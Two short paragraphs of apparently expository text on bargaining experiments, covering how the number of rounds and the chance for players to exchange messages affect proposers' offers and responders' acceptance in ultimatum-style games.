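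More rounds do not always make people more generous. Agranov and colleagues note that in the two-player experiment of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, offers were less equal with two rounds than in the usual ultimatum game. The two-round game had only one responder, who could get at most 25 pence by refusing, so the students could easily work out what to offer. Offers seem to depend on how hard it is to see what a refusal is worth, and the number of rounds is only a rough measure of that difficulty.

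If proposers ask for less because they are unsure what voters will accept, they should keep more once they can find out. Kim cites two experiments, by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman in 2014 and by Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel in 2015, in which players could exchange messages over the computer. Proposers' shares rose significantly, and responders became willing to accept less. In the last games of the session, the median proposer still kept less than the theory predicts.
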